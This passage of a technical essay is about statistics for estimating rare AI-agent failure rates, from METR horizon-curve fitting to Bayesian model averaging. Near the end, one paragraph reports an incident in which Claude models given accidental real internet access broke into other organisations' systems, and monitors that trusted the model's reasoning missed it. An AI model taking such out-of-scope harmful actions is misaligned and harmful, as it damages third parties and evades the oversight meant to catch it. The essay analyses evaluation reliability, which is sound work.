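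Both curves can still fit about equally well because each curve's two parameters are fitted to short and long tasks together. On long tasks, the Weibull's success rate falls towards zero faster than the log-logistic's. Allowing for an occasional success on a very long task therefore requires a lower Weibull shape parameter, which also raises the failure rate on very short tasks. The log-logistic can fit the same successes with a steeper slope. A few results on very long tasks may therefore make the two estimates for short tasks differ.

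For a threshold decision, the factor of 2.2 is a kind of minimum, because it applies when an operator knows the 50% and 80% horizons exactly, and no operator does.

### METR's comparison of alternative curves

In March 2026 Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, compared a wider range of curves on METR's data. These included the usual logistic, the Weibull, a logistic with one slope shared by all AI models, one with a ceiling on reliability, a curve with much thicker tails, and several flexible curves with no fixed formula. Claude Opus 4.6 was the model whose estimates depended most on the choice of curve. Its estimates from the reasonable curves differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

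Barry tested the curves by cross-validation, which means fitting a curve to part of the data and scoring its predictions on the rest. METR's suite has about 80 families of similar tasks, so Barry left out a whole family at a time. The shared-slope logistic did best on both scores used, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each AI model adds more noise than information. The Weibull, the ordinary logistic and most of its variants did about equally well.

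A tie like this is weak evidence about rare failures, because few of the scored predictions are about them. METR's set of very short tasks has only 66 tasks. Even with 230 one-minute tasks, the expected odds favouring the Weibull over the log-logistic would be only about 1.4 to 1 if the Weibull were right about the illustrative agent.

Failures on easy tasks do strongly affect the fits, though. A logistic curve fitted to a strong agent predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there are heavily penalized and make the fitted slope shallower. Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results had improved.

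One of Barry's variants addresses this by multiplying the logistic's success rate by 0.995, so that the agent fails at least 0.5% of the time however easy the task. Barry took the figure loosely from research on human error, without considering it carefully. For the illustrative agent, this change raises the log-logistic's one-minute failure rate from 0.91% to 1.40%, which is over the threshold, but changes the success rates at 91 minutes and 10 hours by less than half a percentage point. The variant is a third candidate model that the operator's data couldn't rule out.

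Broken tasks would have the same effect. If one task in 200 were impossible or wrongly scored, an agent that followed the log-logistic curve would appear to fail 1.40% of one-minute tasks. Ten such tasks in a test of 2,000 could lead the operator to choose the wrong curve.

### Why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon

These results help explain why METR reports no time horizon above 80%. METR says a 99% horizon would need a larger and cleaner task suite that includes very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. It also says the result would be much more sensitive to the choice of method. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors would prefer a flexible curve to the two-parameter logistic, but METR has too few tasks to fit one with many more parameters.

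METR suggests 300 tasks per band of task lengths, which would be enough for a rough estimate but not for the illustrative decision. If an agent failed 3 of 300 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would run from about 0.2% to 2.9%, which includes both curves' predictions and the threshold.

Analysts disagree even about the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, so an 80% horizon can mean two things. The "typical" horizon applies to a task of average difficulty for its length, and the "marginal" horizon applies to a task drawn at random from those of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. It is the relevant one for an operator who can't tell in advance which tasks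 are hard. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

Moss first thought METR's figure was a typical horizon that overstated what agents could do. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the logistic fit pools every task of a given length, which makes the figure closer to a marginal horizon, and Moss withdrew the claim. Barry had built a similar model and agreed that the marginal horizon was the right one, but got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent models. Barry guessed that the difference came from tasks whose human times were only estimates. Moss's model treats errors in those times as real differences in difficulty, which shortens the marginal horizon. Moss thought that treating the human times properly would leave the 80% horizon depending largely on prior assumptions. If so,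 a 99% horizon would depend on them even more.

All of these formulas may also underestimate failure rates on short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one flexible curve, shared by all the AI systems, to show how task difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Under the log-logistic, the illustrative agent fails on about 10% of 30-minute tasks. If its failure rate stayed level down to two minutes, it would also fail on about 10% of two-minute tasks, compared with 1.5% under the log-logistic and 2.2% under the Weibull.

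The flat stretch may be peculiar to METR's tasks, but an operator who compared only the log-logistic and the Weibull would never consider that their own work might have one. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 of their measures. However, the measures that targeted particular horizons used only the 50% and 80% horizons, so they don't show how well any curve predicts at 99%.

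### Whether the hazard falls within a task

Ord and Hamilton read the shape of the horizon curve as evidence of how an agent's hazard changes as it works. If the hazard falls, the agent becomes more likely to finish as it gets further through a task. Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the horizon curve can't support this reading, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve.

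Suppose, for example, that half of all tasks carry a constant hazard of 2% per minute of human time and the other half carry a constant hazard of 0.05%. Among very short tasks, the average hazard is about 1% per minute. Among two-hour tasks, the agent fails nearly all of the high-hazard tasks, so most of its successes are on low-hazard ones, and the curve's implied hazard is about 0.2% per minute. An analyst who saw only the curve would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes safer as a task goes on.

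Zhao shows that this can happen for any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, because each such curve is exactly a mixture of constant-hazard curves. The slope is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. The illustrative agent meets this condition, with a ratio of 0.15.

The result extends to rising hazards. Let $w$ be the shape of the hazard within a task, so that it falls if $w$ is below 1 and rises if $w$ is above 1. In Zhao's model, a task of length $t$ has success probability

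$$p = e^{-Z\,(t/c)^{w}}$$

where $Z$ is the task's difficulty, which varies from task to task, and $c$ is a constant. With a suitable distribution of $Z$, this model reproduces a log-logistic curve of slope $s$ for every $w$ from $s$ upwards, and a Weibull curve of shape $k$ for every $w$ from $k$ upwards. The illustrative agent's hazard could therefore fall, stay constant or rise within its tasks. The within-task hazard is not identified by a horizon curve, meaning that this kind of data can't determine it, however much of it METR collects.

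The average failure rate on one-minute tasks is the same under all of these explanations, so the result doesn't move the illustrative agent closer to the threshold or further from it. It does affect what the operator should do about the failures. If the risk were concentrated at the start of each task, people could check only the agent's first steps. If some tasks are much harder than others, the operator should try to identify those tasks and send them for review.

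### What repeated runs add

Two agents can have the same average failure rate of 1% but fail in different ways. One has a 1% chance of failing on each task. The other always fails on 1% of tasks and never fails on the rest. A horizon curve can't distinguish them because it uses only the average success rate at each task length.

The two agents would behave very differently in use and in testing. If failures are easy to notice, a second attempt reduces the first agent's failure rate to 0.01% but does nothing for the second agent. In a test with 20 runs at each of 100 randomly chosen tasks, the first agent would fail about 20 times, scattered over different tasks. The second would have a 37% chance of passing all 2,000 runs, because that is the chance that the 100 tasks include none it can't do.

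*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k as the probability that all $k$ succeed. The first agent's pass^2 is 98.0% and the second's is 99%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends estimating each task's success rate from repeated attempts before averaging across tasks, so that differences between tasks can be distinguished from random variation between attempts at the same task.

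Real agents look more like the second one. In the computer-use test, GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 was 87.2% and its pass@5 was 88.0%, so four extra attempts solved less than one more task in a hundred. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent at the fitted success rates, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets.

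Zhao uses this agreement between runs to recover the information missing from the horizon curve. If two runs of a task are independent given its difficulty, both succeed with probability $p^2$, which is

$$p^2 = e^{-2Z\,(t/c)^{w}} = e^{-Z\,(2^{1/w}t/c)^{w}}$$

At any task length, pass^2 equals the success rate of a single run on an equally difficult task $2^{1/w}$ times as long, so comparing the curves of pass^2 and single-run success against task length gives $w$.

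On the log-logistic curve, the illustrative agent succeeds on 84.4% of one-hour tasks. It would solve 76.5% of these tasks twice in a row if the hazard within each task were constant, 80.8% if the hazard rose with $w = 2$, and 84.4% if the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the rest.

The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. If runs launched together share a faulty server, their outcomes will match too often, and the hazard will seem to rise. Zhao therefore also compared runs launched in different batches. The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that the choice of which tasks to rerun doesn't depend on difficulty in a way that changes with length. Treating $w$ as a fact about what happens during a task further requires that a long task behave like a short one carried on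 for longer. METR's data can't be used to test this, since no task appears in them at two lengths.

Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public releases of run-level data, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. No AI model's 95% interval for $1/w$ lay wholly above 1, so the data gave no evidence of a hazard that falls during a task. For all five frontier models in the older release, the intervals from different batches lay wholly below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. The evidence from the newer release is less clear, because nine of ten frontier models had intervals below 1 when all tasks were included, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

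METR's data no longer seem to support a falling hazard. The case for a rising hazard is much weaker, because it depends on how METR obtained its human times. Zhao also points out that $w$ would exceed 1 if tasks simply became harder for AI agents faster than they became longer for people.

Two studies of agents' performance over many steps also report a rising hazard. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the hazard accelerated and advised developers to plan for worse performance than a constant rate would imply. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 runs and reported that success fell faster than a constant failure rate per step predicts. Qwen3 30B, for example, completed 22.2% of long tasks, compared with a predicted 33.0%.

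The averages in *Beyond pass@1* are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. The ten models completed 76.3% of short tasks on average. Long tasks were about four times as long, so a constant failure rate would imply that the models completed about a third of them. They completed 50.5%, and 52.1% of very long tasks. The short and long tasks were different tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain either a fast or a slow decline. Zhao's proposed experiment would avoid this problem by running agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths.

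### A checklist for declaring models indistinguishable

Before telling a decision-maker that the data can't separate two or more failure models, an analyst should work through these steps.

1. **Compare the predictions at the planned task length.** If every candidate model is on the same side of the threshold, the choice between them doesn't affect the decision.
2. **Widen the list of candidates.** Include at least one curve with a minimum failure rate and one flexible curve. Fit them all to the same runs with the same scoring, and let each have its own best parameters, because matching them at two points understates the disagreement.
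3. **Score the candidates on held-out task families.** Count how many of the held-out tasks are close to the planned length. A tie on METR's suite is mostly a tie on tasks much harder than the illustrative agent's one-minute jobs.
4. **Calculate how many independent tasks would separate them.** Compare that number with the tasks available at the relevant length, and discount repeated runs for their correlation. For the illustrative agent the number is about 2,000, or 2,300 if the Weibull is the hypothesis to reject.
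5. **Audit the scoring.** The share of broken or wrongly scored tasks has to be small compared with the gap between the candidates, which is 0.57 percentage points here.
6. **Try to overturn the result.** Repeat the comparison without each task family in turn, with altered human times, and with only the tasks that people were timed on. If the preferred model changes, the data haven't selected one.
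7. **Record what kind of evidence would help.** More runs at 91 minutes and 10 hours would never separate the illustrative agent's two curves, but a large enough set of one-minute tasks could. For the hazard within a task, no number of additional horizon results would be enough, and the analyst should ask for runs on the same task at several lengths.

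## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

The operator of the illustrative agent could avoid choosing between curves by running the agent on one-minute tasks and counting its failures. Even the best possible result, no failures, would only put an upper limit on the agent's failure rate, without showing that the rate is zero.

### What a clean record proves

An agent that fails each task independently with probability $p$ completes $n$ tasks without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. By convention, testers reject any failure rate that would have given a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject is the 95% upper bound:

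$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is $-2.996$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three. Solving for $n$ instead gives the number of failure-free tasks that a threshold requires. The last column below shows how long an agent that does a million tasks a year would take to complete that many.

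| Threshold | Rule of three | Exact number of clean tasks | Time at a million tasks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 240 | 239 | 2 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,995 | 26 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 2,995,731 | 3 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 3 billion | 3,000 years |

The 95% means that an agent worse than the threshold would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that an agent that passed has a 95% probability of meeting the threshold.

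A test that allows no failures also rejects most agents that meet the threshold. If the log-logistic curve is right, the illustrative agent meets the 1.25% threshold but has only an 11% chance of completing 239 tasks without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 0.02%, 58 times lower than the threshold. A longer test can allow some failures. For example, one failure in 378 tasks supports the same claim as none in 239.

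The operator has to set the length of the test beforehand, because an operator who restarts the test after every failure will eventually get 239 clean tasks in a row from almost any agent. If the Weibull curve is right, this would take the illustrative agent about 2,300 tasks on average.

### Why testing can't confirm very low failure rates

Direct testing can verify the 1.25% threshold, but not the limits that aviation sets for catastrophic failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail with a probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer runs for an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

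Butler and Finelli of NASA then asked whether a fitted trend could shorten the testing. Software engineers often test a program, fix each bug as it appears, and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. A log-linear trend through these results reaches the required level only after 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that the trend holds across a range where nobody could check it.

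Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. Suppose that a system has run for a time $t_0$ without failing and that the observer has no other information about it. The probability that it survives a further time $t$ is then

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

so there is an even chance that it fails before it has doubled its clean record. After 239 clean tasks, the illustrative agent would have about an even chance of at least one failure in the next 239. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours needs to have seen a billion already.

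Other evidence provides only limited help. If a development method has produced an adequate system ten times out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of 11/12 that the next system will be adequate. Running several independently written versions and taking a vote improves reliability, but by much less than it would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for every version.

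Neither pair of researchers claimed that one numerical limit applies to all software. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month in service, but that engineers can test ten times a second, would need only about 16 days of testing. The difficulty therefore depends on how many decisions the system makes in use compared with how many a laboratory can test. AI agents are easier to test than flight computers in this respect, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. However, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that once developers can afford millions of simulated tests, confidence is limited by how far they can trust the test environment and the judgement of each result.

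### Adding prior evidence

Bayesian methods can combine the results of a short test with what engineers already know. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors can justify one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that choosing a prior for mathematical convenience adds undefended assumptions, which can dominate the result when the test contains few or no failures.

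Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%". The method then searches all the priors consistent with that belief for the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be the threshold. After a clean record, the worst prior puts probability $\theta$ on a failure rate of exactly $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. The assessor's confidence that the agent meets the threshold after $n$ clean tasks is then at least

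$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

With the threshold at 1.25% and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, an assessor who starts out 90% confident reaches 95% after 65 clean tasks, and one who starts at 80% needs 135. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 255, more than the 239 from the rule of three, so the method doesn't always reduce the number of tasks needed.

The prior belief also has to be about a failure rate well below the threshold. If the assessor can defend 80% confidence only in the log-logistic estimate of 0.91%, the number of tasks the agent must complete without failure rises from 135 to 454. An agent that failed 0.91% of the time would have less than a 2% chance of completing all 454.

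A strong prior can greatly reduce the testing needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares the method with a RAND Corporation study, which found that a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it was as safe as a human driver. Conservative Bayesian inference reduced this to 69 million miles. The formula above gives 69 million for an assessor who is 90% confident, before any road tests, that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers.

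An ordinary prior can also contain strong assumptions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, began with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Under this prior, 4,602 clean runs give a 99% probability that the next 46 will also succeed. They then kept only the total probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rate, and found the prior matching those totals that was least favorable to the claim. Reaching the same 99% probability then took between 39,000 and 47,000 clean runs, depending on the ranges. Most of the apparent strength of the original test therefore came from the prior's exact shape within each range.

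The method can seem too cautious. If the assessor specifies only two ranges and the software fails once, the guaranteed probability of future success is zero, however many times the software also succeeds. Salako and Muhammad defend this result, arguing that the assessor's stated beliefs leave the worst case open. The assessor can fix this by finding evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. Requiring such evidence is reasonable for a nuclear shutdown system, but it makes a vague prior almost useless for an AI agent that everyone expects to fail sometimes.

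Conservative Bayesian inference therefore doesn't refute the argument from the 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini had already shown that an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a million must believe almost all of that claim before testing begins. For very low failure rates, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior, so the prior itself needs to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. Similarly, the operator of an agent could use an ordinary program to block the deletion of records.

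### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone inputs

A clean pass-or-fail record doesn't show whether any of the successes were close to failure. A language model may behave badly once in a thousand answers to one request and once in a billion answers to another. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to forecast failures in deployments much larger than their tests. They call the probability that a request produces the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability.

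The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $P$ of each request in a test set of a few hundred or a thousand, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular outputs.
2. Convert each one to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln P)$, which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least $\psi$. If $S(\psi)$ is that share, the line is $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, with $a$ negative.
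4. Extend the line. In a deployment of $n$ requests, the riskiest should lie near the top $1/n$ of the distribution, so set $S = 1/n$, solve for $\psi$ and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of a random quantity follow one of three patterns, whatever the shape of the rest of the distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel, whose tail becomes a straight line on this scale.

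They compared it with a log-normal model, which assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution and estimates its mean and spread from the whole test set. The two are rival tail models for the same data, much like the illustrative agent's log-logistic and Weibull. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. Both kinds of tail can pass through these two points, and they then give the following forecasts for the riskiest request:

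| Requests in deployment | Gumbel tail | Log-normal tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.21% | 0.14% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 2.2% |

The forecasts differ by a factor of 1.6 at 10,000 requests and a factor of 3 at a million. The gap can be wider in practice, because a log-normal fitted to the whole test set may not match the highest scores.

Jones and colleagues could check which tail was right because they had generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of hazardous information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For the riskiest request, the average error on a base-10 logarithmic scale was 1.7 for the Gumbel method and 2.4 for the log-normal. Although 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, a minority of very large misses raised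 the method's average error. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

The difference was larger for forecasts of how many requests would have an elicitation probability above a fixed level, such as 50%. As the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 requests, the Gumbel method's average error fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.76, while the log-normal method's rose from 3.31 to 4.04. More data can increase a method's error when the extra data mostly describe typical requests and the method assumes the wrong form for the tail.

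Enough data from the tail itself did separate the tail models, which is encouraging for anyone who has to choose between them. But even the better method was off by more than a factor of ten in 28% of cases, although most of the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. In a smaller and more realistic test, which sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average logarithmic error was only 0.17.

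Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, which would mean extending the line only a little further on a logarithmic plot. That expectation is optimistic, since nobody has checked that the line holds at that scale and the forecast depends on just ten scores. The method may suit chat models better than agents. GPT-6 Astra nearly always got the same outcome every time it attempted a given computer-use task, and five attempts per task are too few to show whether a task it completed had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure.

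### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Measuring elicitation probabilities by brute force is expensive. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in 10,000 times, 500 samples will contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They drew answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If $q(x)$ is the altered copy's probability of giving answer $x$, $f(x)$ is the original model's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

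$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

A harmful answer that the copy gives 100 times as often as the original counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimates matched those from brute force but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also showed that testing only one answer per request can miss many failures. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without disguising them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% when it answered each request once, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. Repeated sampling also changed which models looked safer.

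The technique has two limits. It finds only the kinds of failure that the altered copy produces fairly often, so a failure that stays rare in the copy may not appear in a few hundred samples. It also makes the estimate for one request more precise without testing any more requests. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so the risk of any one wording is a poor guide to risk in deployment. They had some success predicting the average and worst risk on new requests by applying extreme value theory to their estimates, as Jones and colleagues had done.

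### Clean records for tasks with several steps

Developers also use clean records to argue that an agent can't complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources and setting up its own infrastructure. The event to rule out here is the agent's success, which is so rare that evaluators divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one and check whether it can reach the next. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what evaluators can conclude if the agent never reaches any of the milestones.

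An agent's chance of finishing a task depends on how much progress it loses when an attempt fails. Suppose the task has $k$ milestones, the agent has the same small probability $p$ of passing each one, and it makes $B$ attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it must pass all the milestones in a row, and its chance of finishing is about $Bp^k$. If it keeps its progress, it can retry each milestone until it passes, and its chance is about $(Bp)^k/k!$, which grows much faster with the number of attempts.

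Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a published evaluation in which two Gemini models had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If the agent had an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone, forty failures in a row would have a 2.5% chance of occurring. From this, they calculated that the agent could make at least 169 attempts before its chance of finishing might exceed 1% if failures erase all progress, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. A computer-assisted proof raised the first figure to 185.

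The gap widens for longer campaigns. To show that an agent's chance of finishing within a million attempts is below one in 10,000, evaluators would need about 1,200 clean runs in the first case and about 16 million in the second. An agent that can save files between attempts is closer to the second case. Evaluators therefore have to determine how the agent will work in deployment before deciding how many tests to run.

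### When test results don't carry over to use

All these calculations assume that the test resembles the agent's actual work, and this assumption matters more as the threshold gets stricter. Suppose one in 1,000 deployment tasks is of a kind the test never included, and the agent fails half of these. Those failures add 0.05 percentage points to its failure rate, which is small compared with a 1.25% threshold but 500 times a threshold of one in a million.

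In September 2026 Anthropic described a mismatch of this kind. During cybersecurity tests, it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. More clean results on those tests would not have shown how the models would behave in this situation. The failure was also not rare once the situation arose. When Anthropic recreated it, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs and two newer models did so in roughly 30%, although Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the recreation was a simulation.

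A test record without failures is weaker evidence when the results depend on each other, even if the tasks are realistic. Repeated runs of a task tend to end the same way, so 30 tasks run eight times each may provide only as much evidence as 30 independent results instead of 240. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 1.25% to 9.5%. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a large effect on reliability claims, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to allow for such departures. Milestone tests have the same weakness, because multiplying the separate probabilities of passing each milestone badly understates the risk if some hidden condition lets the agent pass them all.

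A grader's mistakes have a similar effect. If a grader misses one failure in five at random, the operator needs 299 apparently clean tasks instead of 239. More runs can make up for random misses, but only if the operator knows how often they happen. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) showed that an AI grader's systematic bias doesn't shrink as the number of samples grows. If a grader never recognises a particular kind of failure, a clean record places no limit on how often that failure occurs. In a similar case, Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they read the model's reasoning and accepted its claim that the environment was simulated.

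Finally, test results apply only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that only another long period without failures can rule this out. The cautious approach is to keep counting the earlier failures and assume that the repair changed nothing. With the uniform prior in Salako and Muhammad's example, a single failure raises the total number of runs needed from 4,602 to 9,229.

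An AI agent changes whenever its developer updates the model or its operator alters the instructions or tools. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to carry evidence from one version or environment to the next, but only if the assessor can justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related. Otherwise, the assessor must start counting failure-free tasks from zero again. For the illustrative agent's 1.25% threshold, this takes a few hundred tasks per version, so retesting at each stage of a gradual release is practical. A threshold of one in a million would take three years of failure-free operation, and few operators will keep the same model that long.

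## Averaging over the candidate models

An operator who can't tell which curve is right, and who has too few short tasks to estimate the failure rate without one, can still average the curves' predictions to get a single rate. The standard method is Bayesian model averaging, which weights each curve's prediction by the probability that the curve is right.

### Calculating the weights

The operator first gives each candidate a prior weight, which is the probability that it is right before anyone looks at the data. The next step is to measure how well each candidate predicted the data. A curve such as the Weibull makes different predictions for different values of its parameters, so the calculation averages over those values, using a prior distribution for how plausible each one was beforehand. For a model $M_k$ with parameters $\theta_k$, and data $y$, the result is the marginal likelihood:

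$$p(y \mid M_k) = \int p(y \mid \theta_k, M_k)\,p(\theta_k \mid M_k)\,d\theta_k$$

Multiplying each marginal likelihood by the prior weight, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior weights $w_k$. If model $k$ predicts a failure rate of $p_k$, the averaged failure rate is $\bar p$:

$$w_k = \frac{p(y \mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}{\sum_j p(y \mid M_j)\,p(M_j)} \qquad \bar p = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

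With only two candidates, it is easier to work in odds. The ratio of their marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, and the posterior odds are the Bayes factor times the prior odds (Kass and Raftery, 1995, *Bayes Factors*). A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of the Weibull turns even odds into 3 to 1, which gives the Weibull a weight of 75% and the other model 25%.

The integral can be hard to compute, so analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead. It needs only the best-fitting version of each model:

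$$\text{BIC}_k = -2\ln \hat L_k + d_k \ln n \qquad B_{12} \approx e^{-\frac{1}{2}(\text{BIC}_1 - \text{BIC}_2)}$$

Here $\hat L_k$ is the highest likelihood model $k$ can reach, $d_k$ is its number of parameters, $n$ is the number of observations, and $B_{12}$ is the Bayes factor for model 1 against model 2. The log-logistic and the Weibull have two parameters each, so the penalty terms cancel. Both exactly match the illustrative agent's results at 91 minutes and 10 hours, so their BICs are equal, the Bayes factor is 1, and the posterior weights equal the prior weights.

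Real data come close to this. In Hamilton's refit of METR's data, the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit almost equally well. BIC slightly favoured the log-logistic, but Hamilton found the Weibull a more natural explanation of how agents fail. When the fits are this close, the weights depend largely on such judgements. Zhao also showed that different hazards within a task can produce exactly the same horizon curve. In that case, the Bayes factor between those explanations stays at 1 however many single runs METR collects.

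BIC is also only a rough guide. Kass and Raftery point out that it can misstate the Bayes factor by a constant multiple even in very large samples. When one candidate has an extra parameter, the relative weights also depend on the choice of $n$. Counting METR's six runs of each task as six observations instead of one divides the weight of a three-parameter curve relative to a two-parameter one by about 2.4.

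### The result for the illustrative agent

With equal weights on the two curves, the averaged failure rate for one-minute tasks is

$$0.5 \times 0.91\% + 0.5 \times 1.48\% = 1.19\%$$

This is under the 1.25% threshold, so the operator may leave the agent unattended. The expected loss is about 0.95 units per task, compared with 1 unit for review.

The conclusion reverses once the log-logistic's weight falls below about 0.40. If the two models start at even odds, a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favour of the Weibull, equivalent to a BIC difference of 0.8, is enough to reverse it. On Kass and Raftery's scale, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention". An operator who shares Hamilton's preference and starts with 60% on the Weibull gets 1.25%, almost exactly the threshold, before seeing any data.

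New results change the weights. Suppose the operator starts from even odds and runs 230 independent one-minute tasks:

| Failures in 230 tasks | Bayes factor for the Weibull | Weight on the log-logistic | Averaged failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 1.02% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1.14% |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.46 | 1.22% |
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.34 | 1.28% |
| 6 | 5.20 | 0.16 | 1.39% |

The operator allows unattended use if the test produces up to three failures and forbids it if there are four or more. This rule has a 16% chance of wrongly forbidding use if the log-logistic is right, and a 56% chance of wrongly allowing it if the Weibull is right. Averaging always gives a decision, even when the test is far smaller than the about 2,000 tasks needed to tell the curves apart, but the decision can easily be wrong.

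### Why the most pessimistic model dominates the tail

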